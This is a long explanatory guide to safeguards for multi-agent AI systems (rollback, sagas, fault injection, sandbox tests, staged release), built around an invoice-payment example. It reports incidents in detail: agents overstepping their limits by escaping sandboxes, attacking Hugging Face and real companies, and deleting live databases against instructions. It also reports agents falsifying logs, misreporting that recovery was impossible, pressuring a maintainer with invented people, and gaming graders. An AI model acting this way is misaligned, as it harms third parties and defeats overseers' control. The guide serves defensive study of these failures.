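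A request identifier, often called an idempotency key, prevents a second payment. The harness creates the identifier and saves it outside the checkpoint before the first attempt. Every retry carries the same identifier, and the bank returns the original result if it has already made that payment. The model shouldn't create the identifier, because after a restart it may word its request differently and produce a new one.

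*UndoBench* (2026) measured the effect in 2,880 trials, including cases where a service carried out an action but its reply was lost. Simple retries duplicated the action in 512 of 960 trials, or 53%. With identifiers, the recovery rate rose from 65% to 100% for wire transfers and from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals, with no duplicates in either.

Across all tasks, however, the recovery rate rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the simulated services ignored the identifiers. Only three operations in the test set supported them, and all three recovered every time. A company therefore has to confirm that its bank recognises repeated identifiers, because sending them has no effect if the bank ignores them.

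A corrected payment needs a new identifier, and the company should send it only after the bank has confirmed that the original was cancelled. If the company cancels the payment of 125,000 euros and sends 1,250 under the same identifier, the bank may treat the second payment as a repeat and return the result of the first.

### Rollback

Rollback restores earlier data exactly, so it works best for files and databases the company controls. The software must save what it will need before the action, because a deleted database can't supply its own backup. *CoAgent* (2026) builds this into every tool:

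1. *Prepare* saves whatever a reversal would need. Before deleting a database, it copies the structure and the rows.
2. *Execute* carries out the action.
3. *Reverse* restores the earlier state from the saved copy.

Once the agent's session has committed its work, the system deletes the copy and rollback is no longer possible. Sending external mail and making a payment have no reverse step, so CoAgent marks these tools as unrecoverable and does not run them until every agent ahead in the order has committed its work. This reduces the chance that an agent will send money based on something another agent later withdraws, but it would not help if the earlier agents had all committed to the same false amount.

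Rollback itself can be fast. Cordon's took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials and accounted for 2.9% of the time in its recovery tests. Running the failed step and confirming that the task could continue took most of the remaining time. The trials used scripted failures, so they measured how quickly the software restores a known state, but not how quickly anyone would notice an error such as a misread invoice.

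### Sagas and compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the remaining option is a new action that makes up for the old one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea for databases in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A long transaction could hold on to data that other users needed, so they proposed splitting it into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which finishes on its own. Each step that might need undoing has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If T₃ fails after T₁ and T₂ have finished, the system runs C₂ and then C₁.

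A compensating transaction reverses an earlier step, but it can't undo how that step affected others in the meantime. If transaction T₁ books a seat, compensating transaction C₁ cancels the booking, but someone else may already have found the flight full.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. It records each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with a graph of which steps depend on which. After a failure, it uses the graph to order the compensating actions. The record also lets the system compensate for a step even if the agent that performed it is no longer available.

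*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which proposes a rival system, criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating calls. This is a serious weakness for payments, where a model that misread the invoice could also request the wrong refund. Ordinary code can instead calculate the refund from the bank's record and the corrected amount.

The best direct comparison comes from *Atomix* (2026), which introduced faults into τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no unfinished changes, duplicated actions or missing compensation. At a fault setting of 0.30, the Atomix system had clean successes in 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work had 16 of 30 (53%), a difference that is not statistically significant. A standard saga and several other methods had clean success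 rates of 0% to 7%.

Atomix helped most when a tool had acted but failed before returning its result, which is the case that causes duplicate payments. Atomix also uses compensation, so the low score for sagas doesn't mean compensation is useless. A basic saga has trouble when it can't tell whether a step happened. With only 30 tasks, Atomix's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The tests covered failed calls, which are easier to detect than successful calls with a wrong amount.

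*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that developers decide in advance whether each action can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit permission for actions in the last group. It acknowledges that current systems are further from this part of its design than from any other. One unsolved problem is that compensating for one agent's work can disturb another's when both have changed the same data.

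### The payment and the email

For the invoice company, the remedy depends mostly on when someone discovers the error.

| Moment of discovery | Payment | Email to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payer acts | Nothing to undo | Not sent |
| While the bank is holding the payment | Cancel it, then pay 1,250 euros | Not sent, if the notifier waits for the bank to release the money |
| After the bank has paid | Ask the supplier to return 123,750 euros | Send a correction |

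Holding a payment for a few hours lets the company cancel it before it becomes irreversible. The supplier gets its money a little later, which is a minor drawback for most invoices. But the hold helps only if the company uses it to check the payment, for example by comparing it with the purchase order or having a clerk review the day's largest payments.

Once the money has been sent, the compensating action is to ask the supplier to return it, and the supplier may refuse or be unable to. The supplier could offer credit instead, but it would take 99 more invoices of 1,250 euros to use up the overpayment. The supplier may also act on the email before the correction arrives, so the notifier should run last, after the hold has ended.

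### Finding every step that used the false amount

Correcting one payment doesn't show where else the amount was used. Someone may have run a spending report at noon, or an agent may have used the 125,000 euros to forecast next month's cash. A text search for the amount would miss any total that includes it, just as it misses the checker's "approved".

The company needs a record of which steps used which data. For each step, the harness or gateway should save:

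- an identifier for the workflow and the step, with the time;
- the agent, and the versions of its model, instructions and tools;
- identifiers for every input, including the exact version of the invoice or record;
- the output, with its own identifier;
- each tool call, its arguments, its result and its request identifier;
- any approval, and what the approver saw;
- whether the action is still pending, complete, reversed or compensated.

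An investigator starts with the false record and finds every step that lists it as an input, then looks up the outputs of those steps in the same way until the search finds nothing new. The search will include some steps that received the amount but didn't rely on it, which a person or a second run with the correct amount can rule out. Missing links are more dangerous because they can hide affected steps from the search, so when a harness condenses an agent's history, the summary needs links to the material it replaced.

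If the reader's mistake came from a new version of the PDF software, the company can also use the same record to list every other invoice that version processed, including any with wrong amounts that nobody has noticed.

Agents shouldn't be able to edit these records, and the company should keep them outside any state that a rollback restores. Otherwise, undoing the false amount could also delete the evidence of where it went. Velida's tools keep older health data in a cache for an hour to survive outages. A similar cache in the invoice workflow could return the false 125,000 euros again after someone had corrected the original record.

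## How do the safeguards change from development to testing to deployment?

The invoice company can try every control, including the emergency stop, on made-up invoices and a pretend bank before it risks any money. As the agents move towards real payments, they gain access to more real systems, so the company needs stronger evidence at each step. The table gives one reasonable set of requirements.

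| | Development | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents can reach | Simulated tools, with no internet connection | A closed copy of the company's systems, and the bank's test service | The purchasing system, the bank and email, through the gateway |
| Data | Made-up invoices | Old invoices with altered names and account numbers | Real invoices |
| Credentials | None that work anywhere | Keys that only the test services accept | Short-lived keys for single payments |
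| Who watches | The developers, and a monitor that can pause a run | A tester who didn't build the workflow | A clerk who approves large payments, and an operator who can stop everything |
| Evidence needed to move on | The agents finish ordinary tasks, and forbidden actions fail | Planted errors stop before payment, and the stop and undo procedures work | A low error rate at each level of authority before the next increase |

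The credentials matter most, because a bug in a test that uses a real bank key can move real money. The company should also keep the same gateway and rules at every stage and change only the systems behind them, so that it deploys the controls it tested.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment to its own staff, and external deployment to customers, with a safety review between stages. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be confident how the model will behave. The model's trained behaviour matters more later, when it has wider access. The invoice company buys a finished model, so its own development begins after OpenAI's last stage.

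### Training runs in which models use tools

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model has tools, it can affect other systems before anyone has finished testing it. Training can also teach it to cheat. If a grader checks only whether an invoice is marked as paid, the model might learn to mark invoices as paid without paying them.

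OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a distant aim. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines, which ask developers to:

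- check training tasks and graders so that training doesn't reward cheating;
- hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors that read it;
- track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- attack the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model, and attack every service the model can reach, including stored copies of web pages;
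- keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite;
- monitor runs live, with an alert that calls a person and automatically pauses the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training. OpenAI now trains its frontier models in sandboxes and virtual machines on computers cut off from the internet.

The automatic pause is an important addition to the procedure that OpenAI described in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and flag suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation was a false alarm, they had to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue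 for about an hour, the time one OpenAI model took to find a hole in its sandbox. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run in August while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. This is sensible, but a larger run may produce abilities that the smaller ones didn't. OpenAI itself judges whether the evidence is good enough, with possible review by its own advisory group and oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

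### Simulated tools and copies of real systems

A simulated tool, such as a simulated bank, accepts the same calls as the real one and returns invented replies. It is easy to build and reset, but it behaves the way its developer thinks a bank behaves. A copy of the real system runs the same software on test data, so it reproduces more of that system's bugs and limits.

OpenAI has used simulated tool calls to predict how its models will act after release. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI tested the method on 120,000 records of internal coding work, after analysing about 1.3 million anonymised conversations. Its predictions of overall rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If it predicted 10 incidents in 10,000 tasks, an error of that size would mean the true number was about 7 or 15, and half of the predictions were further off. The method is accurate enough to show which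 problems are common, but not to rule out a rare and damaging one.

A closed copy can hide several faults in the invoice workflow:

- The simulated bank answers immediately, so the payer never repeats a payment after a timeout.
- The simulated bank recognises repeated request identifiers, while the real one ignores them.
- The real payment tool changes its unit from cents to euros, and the copy keeps the old version.
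- The test invoices are clean files, while suppliers send blurred scans.

The model may also behave differently if it can tell that the bank is fake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. It describes failures that appeared when OpenAI's staff began using a model designed for very long tasks, none of which earlier tests had caught.

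Connecting the copy to live services would expose more of these faults, but it would also let the agents do real damage. As a compromise, the company could replay recorded replies from the bank, which are realistic but don't cover new kinds of requests. It could let the agents read live data without changing it. It could also send real payments of a few cents to an account it owns, which would show how long the bank takes to respond and how it handles repeated requests.

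### Fault injection step by step

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors into a test system to see how far they spread. It is useful mainly because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. If the reader agent misreads one invoice in 1,000, the company would have to process about 3,000 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misreading, whereas fault injection lets it create 3,000 misreadings on demand.

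1. *Choose a fault.* It might be a wrong amount, a lost message, a late reply or a tool that returns an error. Past logs are a good source of realistic ones.
2. *Place it.* A wrong amount in the reader's record tests everything after the reader. A blurred scan tests the reader as well.
3. *Run matched cases.* The clean and faulty runs use the same invoice, model version, instructions and starting data, and differ only in the fault. Each pair needs repeating, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.
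4. *Measure the spread.* The tester records which later steps relied on the wrong amount, which control acted first and whether any money moved.
5. *Measure the recovery.* The workflow might return to the correct amount, pass the invoice to a clerk, or stop and leave a payment half finished.

With clean runs, the tester can avoid attributing every error to the fault. Suppose 14 of 200 faulty runs end in a wrong payment, and so do 4 of 200 clean runs. The fault then adds 5 percentage points, not 7. Clean runs also reveal when a control blocks every payment, since such a control would get a perfect score on faulty runs alone.

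A perfect score on a few runs is weak evidence that a control is reliable. If a control misses nothing in n independent runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That is about 10% after 30 runs and 1% after 300.

Researchers have built several tools for this kind of test. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents one that can alter model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It records clean and faulty runs in the same format, but users still have to compare the records themselves. The tool doesn't yet cover faults in an agent's memory.

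*When Messages Go Wrong* describes three other methods of fault injection. AgentChaos alters the model's replies, which simulates an agent that reasons badly. ReliabilityBench makes tools and commands fail, which simulates an outage at the bank. MAS-FIRE covers a broader range of faults in teams of agents, including communication faults. UndoBench's trials with lost replies also used fault injection, as did Yu and colleagues when they altered inputs to build REPA.

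A team that tests only tool failures will learn little about a misread invoice, which produces no error message.

### Which control stops the misread amount first?

Suppose the company plants wrong amounts in its test workflow, where the correct amount is 1,250 euros. The checker compares each amount with the purchase order. The gateway then requires the payment to match the amount the checker approved, applies the daily cap of 10,000 euros, and refers anything above 5,000 euros to a clerk. These rules should produce the following results.

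| Planted error | Controls switched off | First control to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader records 125,000 | None | Comparison with the order |
| The reader records 125,000 | Comparison | Daily cap |
| The reader records 125,000 | Comparison and cap | The clerk, if the clerk refuses |
| The reader records 2,150 | None | Comparison with the order |
| The reader records 2,150 | Comparison | None |
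| The payer requests 2,150 after the checker approved 1,250 | None | Match with the approved amount |
| The reader's record and the order both say 2,150 | None | None |

When every control is on, the comparison stops both of the reader's errors, so they look equally well covered. Switching off the comparison shows that two other controls guard against the larger error but none guards against the smaller one. The company therefore has to make sure that payments stop whenever the purchasing system is unavailable, because it has no other protection for ordinary amounts.

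The tester should also let the run continue after the first refusal, because the payer might split the 125,000 euros into instalments, or a report might already have used the wrong amount. The company should mix the false payment in with routine approvals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, because a clerk who knows that the test contains a planted error will look for it.

### Testing the boundary itself

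Fault injection shows what happens to an error inside the workflow, and a boundary test checks whether the sandbox and the gateway block what they should.

1. List the forbidden actions and every route to them, including built-in tools that the sandbox may not cover.
2. Make each action harmless. The company can put a fake key outside the working folder, set up its own server and leave it off the allowlist, and request 10,001 euros from the bank's test service.
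3. Try a permitted action of the same kind. If the agent's computer has no working connection at all, a failed request to the forbidden server proves nothing.
4. Try the forbidden action with a script. A model might decline to do it, which would test the model and leave the boundary untested.
5. Confirm the refusal from outside. The server's log should show no request, and the bank's test records no payment.
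6. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the tools or the configuration.

GitLab has published a guide to this kind of test for its own agents, using a job that prints evidence of what it could reach. GitLab says the sandbox rules are easy to get wrong, for example on whether banning a domain overrides the recommended list. GitLab's jobs can run without their sandbox, so a job finishing doesn't show that the sandbox works. GitLab also reads sandbox settings only from a project's main branch, so a developer who edits them on another branch and tests there would be testing the old rules.

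Test scripts only try the routes that someone has thought of. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped trying when a sandbox blocked them, while its long-running model kept looking for a way around. A boundary that held for an old model may therefore fail with a new one, even if the rules haven't changed. OpenAI has its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they should be isolated from. A smaller company could run the scripts every night and do this kind of test whenever it changes the model.

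### Staged release

Even after good tests, the company should increase the agents' authority gradually:

1. *Read-only access.* The agents read real invoices, but clerks still make all the payments. The company compares the agents' amounts with the clerks'.
2. *Proposed actions.* The payer prepares each payment, and a clerk sends it.
3. *A small share of cases.* The agents pay a random 5% of invoices below 2,000 euros by themselves.
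4. *Wider authority.* The company raises the share first and the amount later.

Evidence is cheapest to gather in the first step, where a wrong amount costs nothing, so that step is worth running for a long time. If the agents make no mistakes on 300 invoices, their error rate could still be as high as 1%, while 3,000 invoices without a mistake would lower that limit to 0.1%. In the second step, the clerk's approvals are a poor measure of accuracy because people approve by habit, so someone should reread a random sample of the original invoices. Random selection also matters in the third step, because agents that handle only the easiest invoices will look better than they are.

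Before it begins, the company should write down the conditions for returning the agents to an earlier stage. One payment to a wrong account, three wrong amounts in 1,000 or a failed boundary test might be enough to return them to only proposing actions. A new model or new PDF software should send them back to read-only access for a set number of invoices. Any operator should be able to reduce the agents' authority immediately, but increasing it should require a review.

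OpenAI followed a similar path with its long-running model. After failures during limited internal use, it paused access and turned them into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

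This is a good example of going back a stage, but the evidence for going forward again is weak. The replay used a small set of cases, OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action the second time. The cases also came from failures OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards.

Many business products seem to encourage a much faster move to autonomy. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. On platforms for building company agents, users set up an agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by events such as a new email, with no person involved. A company that wants to increase autonomy gradually may have to build the intermediate stages itself.

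### What developers disclose

It is hard for a company choosing an agent to find out which of these tests the developer has done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 kinds of information about each of the 30 agents, including sandboxing, safety tests and emergency stops. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries.

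| Disclosure | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Results of tests by outsiders | 7 |
| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |

A safeguard may exist even if the survey found no information about it. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and didn't test the agents, and a developer may keep its results private. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The survey also stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out specialised agents, such as one sold only for handling invoices.

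The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that many developers publish safety information about the underlying language model but little or none about the agent built on it. This gap is serious because testing the model doesn't show whether a proxy accepts an attacker's key or a sandbox fails to start.

In its 2026 posts, OpenAI disclosed much more than most developers in the index did, including who can pause a run and how quickly. But the posts cover procedures better than results, and outsiders can't easily check them. GitLab's guide is easier for customers to check because they can run the test and see what the sandbox blocks.

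## What have real failures shown about these safeguards?

Agents have caused failures in testing, training and deployment, and some of the companies involved have explained publicly what went wrong. The most detailed accounts concern a July 2026 test at OpenAI that turned into an attack on another company.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access and was supposed to work alone. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards that its commercial products use, because it wanted to measure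 the models' full abilities.

The trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules.

They found one in a shared service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes. Every agent used the same credential for it, and it didn't separate their activity. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began leaving notes for each other. Some agents then used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet.

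OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

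The invoice company could have a similar gap if all four of its agents can write to one shared folder. The gateway would check every payment request but not the notes in the folder.

### The false belief behind the attack

The agents broke rules on purpose, but a cascading error drove much of what they did. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. They kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the false claim spread across the board, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the supposed check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)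 notes that the attack didn't improve their scores.

The spread also resembled that in the experiments on teams of agents. One agent made itself a hub and handed out hundreds of assignments. When METR picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Official-sounding messages were persuasive here too. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, but went ahead when another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

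A few agents read the board, recognised an attack and left, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals correspond to the recovery rate in the adoption model, but they were too rare or too late to end the attack.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. If so, keeping those logs out of the agents' reach was one of the few safeguards that worked in this incident.

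### Warnings that didn't stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July.
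- By 8 July, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

The people who led the July response didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its importance, so they fixed the flaw without addressing the communication. The June alert is more instructive because the monitoring worked and people still let the test continue. An alert helps only if someone has the authority to stop the run and a clear rule for when to do so.

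No safeguard clearly ended the attack on Hugging Face. Activity fell when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems, and a day later the two companies matched stolen credentials from their separate investigations. OpenAI had seen the first signs about eight weeks earlier.

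Stopping everything took even longer. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July they believed they had shut down all use of the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version running and shut it down. An emergency stop therefore needs a complete list of what is running.

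OpenAI has since made several changes:

- Risky code must run in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control.
- Responders are getting a tool that halts every run of a given type at once.
- Monitors now read the models' reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so.
- Training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and new exercises teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

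OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found its product's standing instructions and harness can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, and calls some of the results preliminary.

### Anthropic's unlocked door

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

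Nobody had to break out of anything in these cases. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the test machines had live internet access. The prompt told Claude that it had none and that everything it could reach was a simulation. When the agents searched for their fictional targets, some of them found real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied data and deleted records.
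- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the agent then used.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real targets after it had been unable to abort its task.

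In each incident the agents worked alone, so the error spread from one step to the next rather than from one agent to another. A false statement at the top of the prompt affected every later step, much as a misread amount does. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation and did not revisit the question.

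Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the agent acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection.

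In one experiment, Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The fresh copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system. A reviewer can therefore be useful even if it runs on the same model, as long as it doesn't inherit the agent's assumptions.

Tests of Anthropic's monitors point the same way:

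| Monitor, tested on the three main incidents | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitor that blocks actions during a test | Reliably catches this behaviour |
| Cybersecurity filters from the released Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two |
| Monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5, caught the other two |

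The last monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's mistaken reasoning that the internet was simulated.

None of these monitors covered the tests at the time. The public software site's own security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, and the research model stopped by itself. Anthropic suspects it was luck that the model stopped, because the model usually continued its attack in replays. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office criticises Anthropic for leaving an April incident undetected for about three months and for starting its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. The fourth incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

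Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external tests and some training, and now asks outside testers to do the following:

1. Before each test, check that the sandbox really is closed.
2. Confirm that the task has a solution.
3. State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old prompt made a factual claim about the connection, and the claim was false.
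4. Monitor each run live, and end it if the agent goes outside the limits.

Closing the internet connection isn't an option for agents that need it for their work, so they need limits on what they may do online. In a separate incident, during a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 had internet access by design. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

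### The September pause

In another failure in September, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. This pause was separate from the two-week pause that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August.

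The work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI first made these changes:

- It barred internet access from the training environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the result an "offline world".
- It had teams of its own agents try to escape, and repaired the weaknesses they found.
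- It improved its monitoring and its systems for shutting down a run.

In the escape tests, the agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across boundaries. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

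The new environment's security is less clear. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take more effort. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

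The September failure also warns that repairs after one incident may not prevent another. It happened about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, at a company already spending heavily on containment, and a single wrong setting was enough to cause it.

### Two deleted databases

The best-known failures in deployment are simpler. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

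In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event publicly. The agent was working on a test system when it ran into a credential problem. It found another key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, assuming this would affect only the test system. The deletion took seconds and removed both the live data and the backups.

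In both cases the agent's mistake was only part of the problem:

| | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | Ran a destructive command despite an instruction to change nothing | Guessed what a deletion would affect and didn't check |
| Excessive permission | An agent doing development work could change the live database | A key created for managing web addresses could delete stored data |
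| Backups | Worked, although the agent said they wouldn't | Stored on the volume that the agent deleted |
| Main change afterwards | Replit separated development databases from live ones | Railway added a delay before such deletions take effect |

The main fault in both cases was overly broad permissions. Models will sometimes run the wrong command, and a person could have made either mistake. With narrower access, the same commands would have failed or damaged only a test system. The backups determined how long the damage lasted. Lemkin could restore his data himself, while Crane at first had only a three-month-old copy and depended on Railway to recover the rest.

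Replit's agent also wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. If Lemkin had accepted this, he might have rebuilt the database by hand. An agent that has just caused a failure is a poor source of information about it, so the operator should check the system's state directly.

### Crossing a boundary or making a mistake

These cases range from deliberate boundary-crossing to accidents. A practical test is whether the agent worked around a limit or used access that somebody had given it. It avoids having to decide what a model believed, which Anthropic misjudged at first. By this test, the agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly crossed a boundary, and so did the research model in September. Replit's agent used access it already had. The PocketOS agent is harder to place, because it used a key that nobody had given it for the task, though it apparently wasn't trying to defeat a control.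 Anthropic's agents used access that was open to them, but some then ignored signs that they should stop.

Several safeguards help in both kinds of case:

| Safeguard | Against an agent that works around limits | Against an accidental error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, narrow credentials | It gains less from each key it finds | A wrong command reaches less |
| No connection between test and live systems | An escape reaches only test data | A mistaken deletion destroys only test data |
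| Logs and backups outside the agent's reach | It can't erase the evidence | The company can trace and undo the damage |
| A stop that covers every agent | Other agents can't continue the attack | Other agents can't act on the false result |
| An approved way to give up | It has less reason to look for a forbidden route | It has less reason to guess |

The last safeguard, a way for the agent to abort its task, takes the least effort to add and is the easiest to forget. Impossible tasks in ExploitGym led to attacks, as did the early Opus 4.6 agent's inability to abort its task. The invoice reader needs this option when it can't read a scan.

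Other safeguards mainly address either honest mistakes or deliberate misbehavior. Searching a sandbox for unknown flaws matters much more when an agent is trying to escape. Comparing a payment with its purchase order mainly catches honest mistakes, and a determined agent might alter the order too.

### What a few published cases can't settle

A few incidents can show that a safeguard failed, but not how often. The closest thing to a rate is Anthropic's first count of 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That search missed a set of transcripts, and it covered cybersecurity tests in which agents were instructed to attack something and had fewer safeguards than usual. The rate in ordinary office work is probably much lower.

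The companies also decided most of what outsiders could learn. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, into the root causes of such incidents. Anthropic has agreed to one that will run for at least eight weeks.

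Safeguards that work leave much less of a record than those that fail. None of these companies has published how many failures its sandboxes, permissions or monitors have prevented. The two database deletions became known because customers complained in public, and a company whose own agent deletes its data has little reason to announce it.
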